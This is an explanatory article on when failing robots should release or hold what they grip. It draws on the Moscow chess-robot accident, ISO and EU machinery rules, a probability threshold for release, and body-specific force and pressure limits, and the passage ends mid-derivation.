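# Designing AI-controlled robots to let go when they fail

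## Why a failed robot may keep holding on

In robot safety, the problem of release on failure is whether a robot should let go or keep hold when something goes wrong while it is touching or gripping an object or a person. An ordinary stop often leaves the gripper closed and the arm's joints locked. That is usually right when the gripper holds a heavy casting, which can crush a foot if dropped, but wrong when it holds somebody's hand. Designers therefore have to work out beforehand whether letting go or holding on is safer for each task, and build the robot to fail that way. The international standards for industrial robots are relevant to this problem, as is newer research on robots whose movements come from a trained model instead of a program written line by line.

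### The Moscow chess accident

In July 2022, a robot arm at the Moscow Chess Open caught the finger of a seven-year-old opponent. According to BBC's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old boy's finger during Moscow Open*, a video of the game shows the robot taking one of the boy's pieces, then grabbing his finger after he makes his reply. Four adults rushed over, and Associated Press' *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes them as "struggling to free the boy". He finished the tournament with the finger in a cast. According to Assembly's *How to Conduct a Robot Risk Assessment*, the robot was a tabletop arm with six axes (powered joints) and a two-finger gripper, and it was playing three opponents at once.

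Accounts differ on details. The Times of Israel's *Chess-playing robot turns violent mid-match, breaks kid’s finger* (2022) reports that freeing the finger took 15 seconds, but the same article gets the boy's age wrong and counts three rescuers, so the figure is only rough. ChessTech's *Robot squeezes finger* (2022) holds that the robot merely squeezed the finger and that reports of a fracture were false. That seems unlikely, because Sergei Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, which had hired the robot, told the Russian news agency TASS that it had broken the finger, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the injury.

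*Chess robot breaks boy's finger* (McGourty) gives the most exact account of the sequence. To capture a piece, this robot has to visit the square twice, first to remove the captured piece and then to place its own. It had removed a piece from the square d1. The boy immediately recaptured there, forgetting that the robot still had to return with its own piece, and his finger got stuck.

Chess officials put much of the blame on the boy. The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy’s Finger* (2022) reports that Lazarev said the boy had hurried, and that Sergei Smagin, another chess official, said he had probably broken the safety rules in time trouble. Smagin added that this was the first incident in the robot's 15 years of play. He also called the machine "absolutely safe", according to Silicon UK's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy’s Finger*. But a rule that works only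 if a seven-year-old who is short of time remembers to wait is a poor safeguard, and the operators had some warning that even an expert could misjudge whose turn it was. In 2010, as McGourty recounts, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik offered the same robot his hand for a draw during a pause and had to pull it back very fast when the robot played on. Lazarev himself conceded that the operators had apparently overlooked something and would have to think about better protection, according to the AI Incident Database's *A chess robot in Moscow has broken the finger of its human* (2022).

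Nobody has publicly established the technical cause. The press reports are based on the video and on what officials told Russian news agencies, and BusinessGhana's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old’s finger during tournament in Russia* noted that it was unclear what explanation, if any, the robot's makers had offered. Monash Lens' *A robot breaks a seven-year-old’s finger* (2022) offers one explanation, that the robot misinterpreted the boy's quick movement, but this is conjecture. The public accounts leave open whether the arm had any sensor that could distinguish a finger from a chess piece, how hard its gripper could close, and whether anyone pressed an emergency stop.

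The accounts leave it unclear whether the finger was in the gripper. Assembly reports that the gripper closed on it. But if McGourty's order of events is right, the arm should have been arriving at d1 with a chess piece already in its gripper, and it may have pressed the boy's finger against the board. That would fit The Times of Israel's description of the arm "pinning down" the finger. The difference matters for release because opening the gripper frees a finger between its jaws, but a finger under the gripper stays trapped until the arm goes up.

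### What a stop button can do

On any of these accounts, the accident involved three failures that call for different remedies. First, the robot failed to detect what was in its grip or in its way, and carried on as though there were only chess pieces on the board. Second, it kept squeezing. The footage shows it grab the finger "and hold on", according to ITV News' *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old boy's finger at Moscow Open match* (2022), and people on Twitter reasonably asked why a machine for lifting chess pieces was strong enough to break a finger. Third, there was no quick way to free the finger, and several adults had to work it loose. Mein-MMO's *Chess robot breaks 7-year-old boy’s finger* adds that the operators fumbled with the control pad to no effect, though this is a gaming site's reading of the same short clip and deserves little weight alone.

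Whether a stop button would have helped depends on what a stop does to each part of the machine. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator in the United States, lists four main components of an industrial robot system. The manipulator is the arm itself, a chain of rigid segments and powered joints. The controller is the computer and power electronics that drive the joints. The teach pendant is a hand-held panel used to program or move the arm; the "control pad" in Moscow was presumably one of these. The end-effector is the tool at the end of the arm, such as a gripper, which is made for grasping. The joint brakes also matter. On many arms, a spring applies the brake and electric power holds it off, so the brake closes when the power goes off. Without brakes, an unpowered arm would sag or fall under its own weight.

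Suppose now that somebody presses the emergency stop just after the arm has caught a finger. The mistake about what is in the grip has already happened, and the button does nothing to correct it. The arm stops moving, which is a real gain if it was still pressing downwards. The squeezing may or may not end. Some grippers go slack when they lose power, while others hold on by means of a spring or a gear that cannot run backwards, and the outcome also depends on whether the stop reaches the gripper in the first place. As for a way out, the stop can make matters worse. Once the brakes have closed, rescuers are pulling against a locked arm. (Stops come in several categories, according to whether and when they cut the power, and these differences alter the details.)

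When a stopped robot keeps holding on, it is often doing what its designers intended. Robot makers and standards writers have good reasons for wanting it to keep its load, which might be a car door hanging over a walkway. The consultancy IBF Solutions, in a guide to the 2025 edition of the main robot safety standard, explains that the standard now calls for a safety function for the normal stop, the kind an operator uses at the end of a shift, and that this stop should not release the load unintentionally. A way to free a person therefore has to be designed separately, because a stop button does not provide one.

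### Programs, learned policies and safety functions

The controller of a conventional industrial arm runs a task program, in which a person has set the positions, speeds and gripper commands in advance. The Moscow robot had been playing chess in public for about 15 years by 2022, so it very probably started out as this kind of arm, with chess software choosing the moves. News reports called it an AI, but its skill at chess didn't affect whether it could recognise a finger.

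Newer robots often use a learned policy instead, which is a trained model that turns sensor readings into robot commands. One kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "clear the table", and outputs robot actions. The model infers where the cup is from the images, so nobody has to specify its position. This lets the robot cope with scenes its makers never planned for, but it also means they cannot list in advance everything it might mistake for a cup.

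Many learned policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out wholly or partly before the policy processes a new camera image. If a hand enters the gripper just after the last image, the remaining actions in the chunk do not account for it. A conventional program can fail in much the same way. According to McGourty, the Moscow arm went back to d1 to finish a capture even though the position on the board had changed.

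In safety engineering, a safety function is a control function whose failure would raise the risk of injury and which must therefore meet a stated reliability. A typical example is monitoring the arm's speed against a limit. A learned policy may usually open the gripper when it detects a hand. This behaviour is useful, but it does not count as a safety function until somebody has demonstrated that it meets a stated reliability.

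A machine's safe state is the condition it should reach after a fault so that it causes no further harm. For a circular saw, that means the blade is still and the power is off. But a gripper that stops moving with a finger in it keeps hurting the person, so engineers can go wrong by treating stillness as the safe state of every machine.

### The standards and whom they cover

The main rules for industrial robots are two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), both issued in new editions in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (ISO 10218-1) covers the robot alone, which it treats as an incomplete machine, an arm and controller that do not yet have a job. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (ISO 10218-2) covers the finished installation, including the end-effector, the workpieces and the task program. Robot manufacturers mainly need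 Part 1. Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that fit a tool to an arm and install the result in a workplace. Integrators normally add the gripper, so most decisions about release belong under Part 2. Both parts also have a heading for movement without drive power, separate from the sections on stopping. The full texts are for sale, with Part 2 priced at 227 Swiss francs, but the contents lists and introductions are free.

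An older document, ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), still appears in manuals and risk assessments. This technical specification supplemented the previous editions with requirements for people and robots sharing a workspace, including limits on contact force. Most of its requirements are now in Part 2. ISO has not withdrawn the 2016 text but has listed it for revision since June 2025, and a designer starting today would do better to work from Part 2.

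ISO/TR 20218-1, *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems — Part 1* (2018), gives guidance on grippers but, as a technical report, does not set requirements as the standards do. It includes maximum and minimum grasping force among the limits for integrators to consider, and has separate passages on grasping, vacuum and magnetic grippers. It also suggests building force sensors into the end-effector that are more sensitive than the arm's. This is relevant to the Moscow incident because an arm may detect nothing unusual while its gripper closes on something as small as a finger. The report refers throughout to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, so readers have to match its references to the new edition, which has an annex on end-effectors.

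The stop categories come from a more general standard, IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), which the International Electrotechnical Commission amended in 2021. It covers the electrical equipment of all kinds of machines, starting at the point where the electrical supply comes in. But many grippers run on compressed air, and for pneumatic systems ISO 10218-1 refers to a different standard, ISO 4414. An arm's electrical stop can therefore work correctly without determining what a pneumatic gripper will do.

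The 2025 texts use the term "collaborative application" and never "collaborative robot" (or "cobot"). A collaborative application is a robot task designed so that people and a moving robot may share the same space. ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to Part 2 that only the application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. An arm that halts at a light touch is still dangerous with a blade bolted to it. ISO gives the example of a small payload that can hurt people, such as a hot metal bolt, and a large one that cannot, such as a box of paper tissues. The 2018 report on end-effectors similarly notes that the hazards of the tool and workpiece can be more or less severe than those of the arm's motion.

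Manufacturing Dive expects the change to affect how companies design, certify and market these machines. A buyer cannot tell from the label "cobot" whether an arm's gripper will open after a fault.

All of the ISO documents above have a limit that the Moscow accident falls on the wrong side of. The ISO 10218 series is for industrial environments, which ISO describes as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people allowed near the robot are working adults. Warehouses and laboratories count. Homes do not, and ISO expressly leaves out consumer products, service robots to which the public has access, medical and healthcare robots, and the lifting or transporting of people. So a household robot that runs a VLA is outside the scope, and so is a machine that lifts patients out of bed. The chess robot was industrial hardware, but a tournament hall full of children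 is not an industrial environment. (The 2025 edition of Part 1 does not apply to robots made before its publication either.)

The standards are still useful to someone designing for the home. ISO remarked in the 2016 specification that its safety principles could be useful in other areas of robotics, and designers have no good reason to ignore what factories have learned about grippers, brakes and stops. But a force limit written for working adults may not protect a seven-year-old's finger.

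## Deciding whether release or hold is the safer failure

Whether a robot should let go or hold on depends on the task, and often on the stage of the task. Suppose an arm takes a finished part from a lathe, carries it across a workshop and hands it to a worker. Dropping the part on the way could injure someone's feet, but a gripper that stays closed at the handover could injure the worker's fingers, so neither response is right for the whole job. Designers decide between them in the risk assessment, where they list a machine's hazards and choose how to reduce each one. ISO 10218-2 has a heading for assessing contact between moving parts and operators, and ISO's 2018 report on end-effectors gives practical examples and lists hazards by tool function.

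### Listing every contact

The designer first lists every way the robot can act on an object or person, including grasps, pressing contacts (such as pushing a part into a fixture) and postures in which someone would get hurt if the arm sagged or stayed put, such as reaching across a person's lap. The list has to include unintended contacts, because a gripper that can close on a chess piece can also close on a finger. If the robot runs a learned policy, there are no written positions for the designer to step through, so the list has to cover anything that fits between the jaws and anywhere the arm can reach.

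For each entry the designer asks two questions. If the robot freezes and keeps holding until help comes, who gets hurt, and how badly? If it lets go at the worst possible moment, who gets hurt then? The answers should include people standing below or nearby as well as the person using the robot. The designer then records a safe state for the entry, with separate instructions for the arm and the gripper. Power loss needs its own line, since a robot without power has fewer options than one with a faulty camera. Some typical entries might look like this:

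| Contact | Harm if the robot holds | Harm if the robot releases | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casting carried over a walkway | None while the grip and brakes last | Crushed foot or worse | Hold, and keep people out from under it |
| Small part picked from a shared bench | Crushed finger, if the jaws have caught one | A part lands on the bench | Stop the arm and open the gripper |
| Tool pressing a part into a fixture | Hand trapped under the tool | Little, if the part stays put | Take off the pressure and raise the tool slightly |
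| Mug of hot coffee above a table | Little, if the mug stays level | Scald | Hold level, then set down |
| Patient in the robot's arms | Pressure on the skin, distress | A fall | Hold, then lower onto the bed |
| Two-legged robot carrying a box | The robot may topple if its joints lock | The box lands on someone's feet | Keep balancing, put the box down, then crouch |

### Power failure and falling loads

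European machinery law strongly favours holding when the power fails. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, the successor to the Machinery Directive of 2006, requires that losing the power supply or a network connection must not lead to hazardous situations. The network requirement matters if a robot's learned policy runs on a remote computer. The Regulation also requires particular attention to several points, including that no moving part of the machine, and no "piece held by the machinery", may fall or be ejected.

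This wording covers only failures of power and communication, so it does not forbid a working robot from opening its gripper when a sensor detects a hand. "Piece" most naturally means a workpiece, and freeing somebody's hand does not make a workpiece fall. But a gripper that opens whenever the power goes off, in order to protect hands, will also drop whatever else it is carrying, so the requirement counts against this simplest kind of automatic release. It makes no exception for light objects. A manufacturer could argue that a falling box of tissues is not a hazardous situation, but would have to defend that argument in the risk assessment.

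Lifting machines must meet further requirements. Their loads must not creep dangerously or "fall freely and unexpectedly", even in a partial or total power failure, and their holding devices must prevent inadvertent dropping. The words "freely", "unexpectedly" and "inadvertent" do not rule out lowering a load under control or releasing it deliberately. Where magnetic or vacuum pads do not fully meet the requirement on dropping, the Regulation requires their makers to state the limits of use.

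A normal stop raises the same problem. Once the machine has stopped, the Regulation requires it to cut the energy supply to the actuators, the motors and cylinders that move it. A gripper that needs power to hold would then drop its load. The designer can choose a gripper that holds without power, have the robot put the load down first, or use what the Regulation calls an operational stop, which keeps the power on as long as the control system monitors that the machine stays stopped.

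ISO 10218-2 has headings on position holding and power loss. A free annex to the European edition matches the standard's clauses to the 2006 Directive, but it does not cover the new Regulation, so a manufacturer cannot use it to show conformity with that. For falling or ejected objects, the annex lists only the general clause on end-effectors, which it also lists for power failure and the control of lifted loads. An assessor worried about falling loads should therefore look at the gripper first, and not assume that good brakes on the arm are enough. ISO's report on end-effectors supports this approach. A study of humanoid robots by IEEE (2025) quotes it as recommending that "loss of power does not lead to loss of load".

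### When a hand may be in the grip

The case for release is that a robot squeezing a person's hand keeps hurting it until the grip ends, while a falling object does its damage only once, and often nobody is underneath.

The Machinery Regulation supports release here too. An emergency stop must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, trigger "certain safeguard movements" or allow somebody to trigger them. If a gripper has closed on a hand, the hazardous process is the squeezing, which continues if the stop leaves the jaws clamped. Opening the jaws is a good candidate for a safeguard movement, provided anything else the gripper holds can fall safely.

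The legal preference for holding after a power cut is compatible with release after an emergency stop. The two aims conflict when the power fails while a hand is in the grip. The robot has no power to open an electric gripper, and a gripper that opened automatically in every power cut would drop loads even when no one was trapped. Designers can keep the grip too weak to do serious harm, or give rescuers a manual release.

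A robot may also be unable to tell a hand from a workpiece. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot told to wash a cup. They note that a closed gripper does not by itself confirm a secure grasp, so they distinguish records of attempted grasps from records of confirmed ones. By the same reasoning, a closed gripper could be holding a finger instead of the cup. The designer has to decide what the robot should do while it is unsure.

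### A rule for uncertain cases

A simple calculation shows how sure the robot needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that a person is in the grip. Let *H* be the harm of holding on if a person is there, and *D* the harm of dropping the object if nobody is. Suppose for now that holding an object does no harm and that releasing a person does none either. The expected harm of holding is then *p* × *H*, and the expected harm of releasing is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Releasing is better when

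*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (*H* + *D*) > *D*, so the robot should release when

*p* > *D* / (*H* + *D*)

For example, a gripper holding a plastic part above a bench might be strong enough to crush a finger. If a crushed finger counts as 50 units of harm and a dropped part as 1, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The robot should therefore let go even when it is about 98% likely that no one is in the grip. In 51 cases exactly at the threshold, on average one involves a person and fifty involve only a part. Releasing every time causes fifty drops, and holding every time causes one injury, so either policy does 50 units of harm. Above the threshold, releasing does less harm.

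If the squeeze and the drop would be equally harmful, the robot should let go once the probability that a person is trapped reaches 50%. The threshold is higher if the drop would be worse and lower if the squeeze would be worse. A designer who sets a hand detector to trigger at 50% because that seems neutral is in effect treating a crushed finger as no worse than a dropped part.

The rule also helps explain why a gripper should usually hold in a power cut. A power cut is equally likely whether or not a hand is in the jaws, so *p* is the share of working time during which one is. If that share is 0.1%, it is well below 2%, and the gripper should hold. If a sensor detects unexpected resistance between the jaws, *p* can rise to 10% or more, and then the same gripper should open.

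The rule leaves out the harm that releasing can do to a gripped person, for example if the load lands on their arm, and the harm that holding an object can do when nobody is caught. To include both, *H* should be the harm to a gripped person from holding minus the harm from releasing, and *D* should be, when no one is gripped, the harm from releasing minus the harm from holding. If holding would do a trapped person 50 units of harm and releasing would still do 30, *H* is only 20, and with *D* at 1 the threshold rises to about 5%. If releasing would hurt a gripped person more than holding, as it may when the robot is carrying them, *H* is negative and the formula no longer applies.

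The choice also depends on time, because the harm of holding grows with every second, whereas a drop is over quickly and cannot be undone. If another sensor reading can settle whether to release or hold within a few hundredths of a second, the robot should usually take it, but it should not wait for a supervisor to decide.

The numbers are also uncertain. People disagree about how many broken parts are as bad as one broken finger, and a falling load may hit someone who had nothing to do with the robot. The probability is even harder to estimate. A 2% threshold works only if the detector can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and it takes a lot of testing to show that a learned model can do so. When one harm is 50 times worse than the other, it is more practical to open at any credible sign of a hand. However, needless drops break parts, and operators who get tired of them may switch the function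 off.

### Between gripping and dropping

The rule compares only releasing and holding, but a robot with working motors can take other actions that reduce one of the harms. These actions belong in its fallback, the behaviour it uses when its normal behaviour is stopped or judged unsafe.

The robot can loosen its grip to the minimum needed to hold the object. When two flat fingers hold something by friction, each must press with a force of at least *mg* / (2*μ*), where *m* is the object's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. For a half-kilogram bottle and a coefficient of 0.5, this is about 5 newtons per finger, roughly the weight of the bottle. While the arm is moving, the gripper needs extra force to accelerate the bottle. Once the arm has stopped, the gripper can release that extra force, keeping a margin for wet or slippery surfaces. If loosening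 the grip cuts the harm of holding from 50 to 5, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 2% to about 17%, and the robot will drop far fewer parts unnecessarily.

Lowering the load before opening the gripper reduces the harm of the drop. It suits a heavy load with nobody beneath it. It would be a bad response to an accident like the one in Moscow if the boy's finger was under the gripper, because the arm would press harder on it. A hand caught in the jaws would also be squeezed and carried down with the load until the gripper opened. Lowering also depends on a secure grip, and the jaws can be closed without holding the object securely.

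Retreating means backing the arm away along the path it has just taken, which was clear a moment ago. This frees a hand pinned between the tool and a table. If the hand is between the jaws, the jaws have to open first, or the arm will drag the person along. For autonomous mobile machines, the Machinery Regulation allows a remote supervisor to move the machine to a safe position only if the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly.

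Finally, the robot can pass the load to a rack, a second arm or a person, which is the best choice for things it can neither drop nor hold for long. Gao and colleagues note more generally that when a robot fails at a task, it needs a way to recover, end the task safely or get help.

All of these need power and some working control, so a fallback should have several levels. If only the camera has failed, the robot might lower the load and open. If the main computer has failed but the motor controllers still work, it might carry out one short movement stored in advance. With no power at all, the outcome depends on springs, brakes and friction. A designer who records only "lower, then open" as the safe state has not decided what should happen when the power fails.

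### Hot and sharp loads

A hot or sharp load can make both holding and releasing dangerous. ISO gives the example of a hot metal bolt. If the robot is pressing the bolt against someone's arm, holding on deepens the burn, but if the bolt is above someone's lap, letting go causes one. The safe state therefore depends on where the load is as well as what it is. One solution is to divide the route into stretches, each with its own fallback and a heatproof tray within reach, and to keep the route away from people where possible.

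If a robot fails while carrying a knife through the air, it should normally stop and keep hold of the knife, because a still blade seldom cuts anyone. If the blade is already pressing on somebody, the robot should first take the pressure off, because opening the gripper could let the knife slide. Designers can often avoid the dilemma by changing the load, such as by adding a sheath to the knife or a lid to a cup of coffee, so that both holding and dropping it do less harm.

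ISO 10218-2 does not cover hazards from handling loads whose nature could make them dangerous, such as molten metals, acids and radiating materials. So an integrator who wants a robot to pour molten aluminium has to work out the safe state from knowledge of the foundry process.

### Handing an object to a person

In a handover, the robot is supposed to let go, and the danger is that it does so too early or too late. A basic handover controller opens the gripper when it senses a pull on the object. If the pull was only an accidental nudge, the object falls. Software can also cause drops, as when someone interrupts a vision-language-action (VLA) model mid-task and the robot lets go of a bottle.

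Dropped objects are likely to be common enough to plan for. China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. They call for one-armed grasps to succeed at least 90% of the time with rigid objects and 85% with soft or fragile ones, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily interview with one of the drafters. A robot that only just met the first figure would fail at one rigid grasp in ten.

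A fail-safe handover adds a check after the gripper begins to open. If the object starts to accelerate downwards, the person does not have hold of it, and the gripper closes again. This has to happen fast because a falling object drops about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second, and a small one may already be out of the gripper's reach by then.

Re-grasping is risky because it closes the jaws just when the other person's fingers are closest to them. The rule from earlier shows when this is acceptable. Suppose the jaws have a 30% chance of catching a finger, and a dropped glass has a harm of 2. If the gripper can crush a finger, with a harm of 50, the threshold for staying open is 2/52, or about 4%, so the robot should let the glass fall. If the gripper closes so gently that a caught finger has a harm of only 1, the threshold is 2/3, so the robot should try to catch the glass. A re-grasp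 should therefore use its own low force setting, and the gripper should open again if it closes on something that isn't shaped like the glass.

A walking robot must also keep its balance during a handover, since a person who pulls on the object also pulls on the robot. IEEE's suggestions for future test methods include one in which a humanoid hands something to a person or guides them, while testers measure the forces between the two and how close the robot comes to losing its balance.

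### Lifting a patient

A robot that is lifting a patient out of bed should nearly always keep holding if it fails, at least until it has lowered the patient onto something. The simple rule would make it let go, because a person is certainly in the grip and so *p* is 1, which is above any threshold. But that rule assumes that releasing a gripped person does them no harm, and this patient would fall to the floor. The choice depends on whether being held for longer would harm the patient more than falling would.

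ISO 10218-2 does not apply to lifting people, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation has a chapter on it, with strict rules on anything that could lead to a fall. (A patient lift may also fall under medical device law.) Lifting chains must generally be able to hold four times their maximum working load for goods and eight times for people. If ropes or chains suspend the carrier, the part of the machine that supports the person, there should generally be at least two, each with its own anchorage. The carrier must not tilt so far that its occupant might fall out. The occupant should usually be able to control the upward and downward movement, generally with a control that works only while they keep pressing it. When they stop pressing, the carrier stops where it is and continues to hold them.

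The drafters were probably thinking more of platforms and lifts than of robot arms, but their definition of a carrier is broad enough to include a pair of arms under a patient's back and knees. For such a robot, the equivalent of a second rope would be a support that keeps the patient up when one joint or motor fails.

Holding can still harm the patient. An arm may be pressing on the patient's chest, or the patient may need urgent treatment that nobody can give during a lift. The safe state should therefore be to hold and then lower the patient slowly, and carers need a way to do the lowering by hand if the power is off. The patient's hand could also get caught in a joint during the lift. The list of contacts has a separate entry for this, and freeing the hand must not loosen the arms that carry the patient.

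### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The argument so far has assumed that a robot can stop without causing further harm. A two-legged robot may not be able to, because it stays upright only by continually adjusting its balance and may fall on somebody if it loses power. IEEE points out that having all the joints braked and the power off is a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but not necessarily for a humanoid, because a locked pose may be unstable. The usual advice that a power cut should not lead to a dropped load is not much use if the robot falls while holding the load.

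Letting go can make a robot fall. Some legged robots steady themselves with their arms, for example by gripping a handrail. A robot that drops a heavy box also abruptly shifts its centre of mass and has to correct for it. The designer should therefore record the grip and the balance together, and specify the order in which the robot puts down the load, lets go of any support and lowers itself.

IEEE's possible classification of robots includes five levels of behaviour for an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0, every component loses power at once. At level 1, brakes absorb the robot's energy. At level 2, the robot curls up to make itself smaller, regardless of its surroundings. At level 3, the robot examines its surroundings, then plans and carries out a move to a safe state. A sub-level covers robots that keep enough power in their joints to do this after the main supply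 fails. At level 4, the robot always moves so that a sudden failure would not endanger anyone nearby, for instance by holding a pose from which it would collapse away from people.

Level 4 is the most attractive because it does not depend on anything working after the fault, but it severely restricts the robot. While a humanoid is supporting someone's weight as they get out of a chair, it can hardly keep a pose from which it would fall away from them. Level 3 restricts the robot less but relies on its sensors and planning after something has already gone wrong. Engineers usually rate a safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. IEEE argues that this measure suits balance poorly, because a robot can fall on uneven ground even when no component has failed. A robot can also hit people with the moves it makes to keep its balance, such as swinging an arm or taking a quick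 step.

Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, calls stability the number one safety concern with humanoids and notes that no current standard fully addresses the risks of dynamic balance. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology, even though most of the research was about physical safety.

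The standard meant to fill the gap is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO lists the standard as a committee draft whose consultation has begun, so its requirements may change. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around the middle of 2028. DIN, the German standards body, opened a project in January 2026 to prepare the European version (*Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*).

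ISO 25785-1 is unfinished and will cover only the robot itself, with integration left to a separate second part. Like ISO 10218, it applies only to industrial workplaces. A humanoid that carries laundry around a house will come under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, which ISO is revising. The 2024 draft of the revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has headings on power failure, instability while carrying loads and moving the robot in an emergency. The revised text had reached the formal approval stage but had not yet been published. Until these standards appear, according to IEEE, the manufacturer alone must prove that a balancing robot is safe enough.

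## Setting limits on contact force and pressure

The harm a robot does by holding on depends on how hard it presses, which designers can limit in advance. In power and force limiting, they keep force and pressure below set limits wherever any part of the robot could touch a person. These limits usually come from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification on collaborative robots, and vary with the part of the body and whether that part can move away.

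### Bumping and clamping

In transient contact, nothing clamps the body part, so it can move away. A robot arm that hits someone's elbow in open space pushes the elbow aside, and the force soon disappears. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp the body part between a moving part and another surface, such as the opposite jaw of a gripper or a tabletop. The Moscow accident was quasi-static whether the boy's finger was between the jaws or under them. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park et al., 2019) reports that clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries that industrial robots cause.

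Clamping usually begins with an impact. The force on a trapped hand jumps when the moving part hits it, then settles at the level the motors and brakes maintain. Testers therefore divide the force record at half a second. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) applied a limit of 280 newtons (N) to the back of the hand during the first half-second and 140 N after that. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, also compares the lasting force with the clamping limit and any initial peak with the higher limit for short contacts.

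The half-second rule is for reading force records. A hand stuck for 0.4 seconds has still been clamped rather than bumped, because it could not move away during that time. This makes a large difference to how fast the robot may safely be moving when it makes contact.

### Limits for different parts of the body

The DGUV guide reproduces the table of limits that ISO adopted in its specification. For the back of the non-dominant hand, the clamping limits are 140 N of force, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and 190 N/cm² of pressure. Both double for transient contact. The table covers 29 points on the body, including these:

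| Point on the body | Force when clamped | Pressure when clamped | Transient contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 140 N | 190 N/cm² | Double |
| End joint of the non-dominant forefinger | 140 N | 220 N/cm² | Double |
| Forearm muscle | 160 N | 180 N/cm² | Double |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 120 N/cm² | Double |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | Double |
| Thigh muscle | 220 N | 250 N/cm² | Double |
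| Middle of the forehead | 130 N | 130 N/cm² | No increase |
| Chewing muscle (face) | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No increase |

The limits for the head and face are no higher for brief impacts than for longer contact. DGUV goes further and tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot reach anyone's head. It also says that any clamping designers cannot prevent should affect only the arms and hands.

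These numbers have stayed the same for a decade. ISO wrote in the introduction to *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) that it expected the values "to evolve in future editions". But Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 kept the values. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) also report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that Annex M of the new edition has the same limits.

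Their status did change. Annex M is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and sets no requirements, but the binding text refers to it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the binding text now also requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures, and to state the limits, contact areas and effective masses in the instruction handbook. The European Union listed the European version of the standard under the 2006 Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, manufacturers who apply it are now presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

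### Why force alone can mislead

Pressure is force divided by contact area. Suppose a gripper traps the back of someone's hand with a force of 20 N, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. This is a seventh of the force limit. If the contact is a metal edge with an area of 0.1 cm², the pressure is 20 / 0.1 = 200 N/cm², which exceeds the pressure limit for the non-dominant hand and equals the limit for the dominant one. A 2 cm² pad would reduce the pressure to 10 N/cm², far below both limits.

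This calculation gives the average pressure, but the table limits the peak. Real edges often produce higher peaks than the calculation suggests because pressure concentrates at corners and burrs. DGUV observes that when a robot clamps a hand or forearm, pressure is usually the deciding factor because of the edges of tools and workpieces.

Padding can keep pressure within its limit, but a force limit is still needed because, as DGUV explains, a soft, broad contact can overload the deeper tissue or knock somebody over. The limits for the back of the non-dominant hand are 140 N and 190 N/cm², and a contact area of about 0.74 cm² reaches both at once. The pressure limit applies first below that area, and the force limit above it. A 2 cm² pad could press with 380 N before it reached the pressure limit, which is nearly three times the permitted force.

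Zanella and colleagues miss this when they suggest that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² would let a robot move twice as fast. They calculate the permitted force as pressure times area, so their conclusion holds only while pressure is the tighter limit. On the back of the hand, force becomes the tighter limit before the area reaches 1 cm².

The pressure limit applies to the workpiece as well as the gripper. Even a "wimpy" robot needs guarding if it handles a knife, as Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots points out in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016). A blade's edge has so little area that almost any useful force would push the pressure over the limit. This is a problem for a household robot with a learned policy, which may pick up a sponge and then a fork, because its designers can choose the shape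 of its fingertips but not the shape of everything it will hold.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

The faster an arm moves when it hits a hand, the greater the force. ISO/TS 15066 includes a formula that converts a force limit into a speed limit, and Zanella and colleagues show how it is derived. They model the robot and the hand as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the hand's soft tissue. The robot's effective mass, *m*_robot, is the mass that takes part in the collision, which is less than the robot's total mass. The hand's effective mass is *m*_hand, and the spring's stiffness is *k*.

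The robot arrives at speed *v* while the hand is still. The spring compresses, slowing the robot and speeding up the hand, until both move at the same speed. At that moment the compression is greatest, and so is the force. Because momentum is conserved, the shared speed is *v* × *m*_robot / (*m*_robot + *m*_hand). The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it, and the difference is

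½*μv*², where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*_hand + 1/*m*_robot

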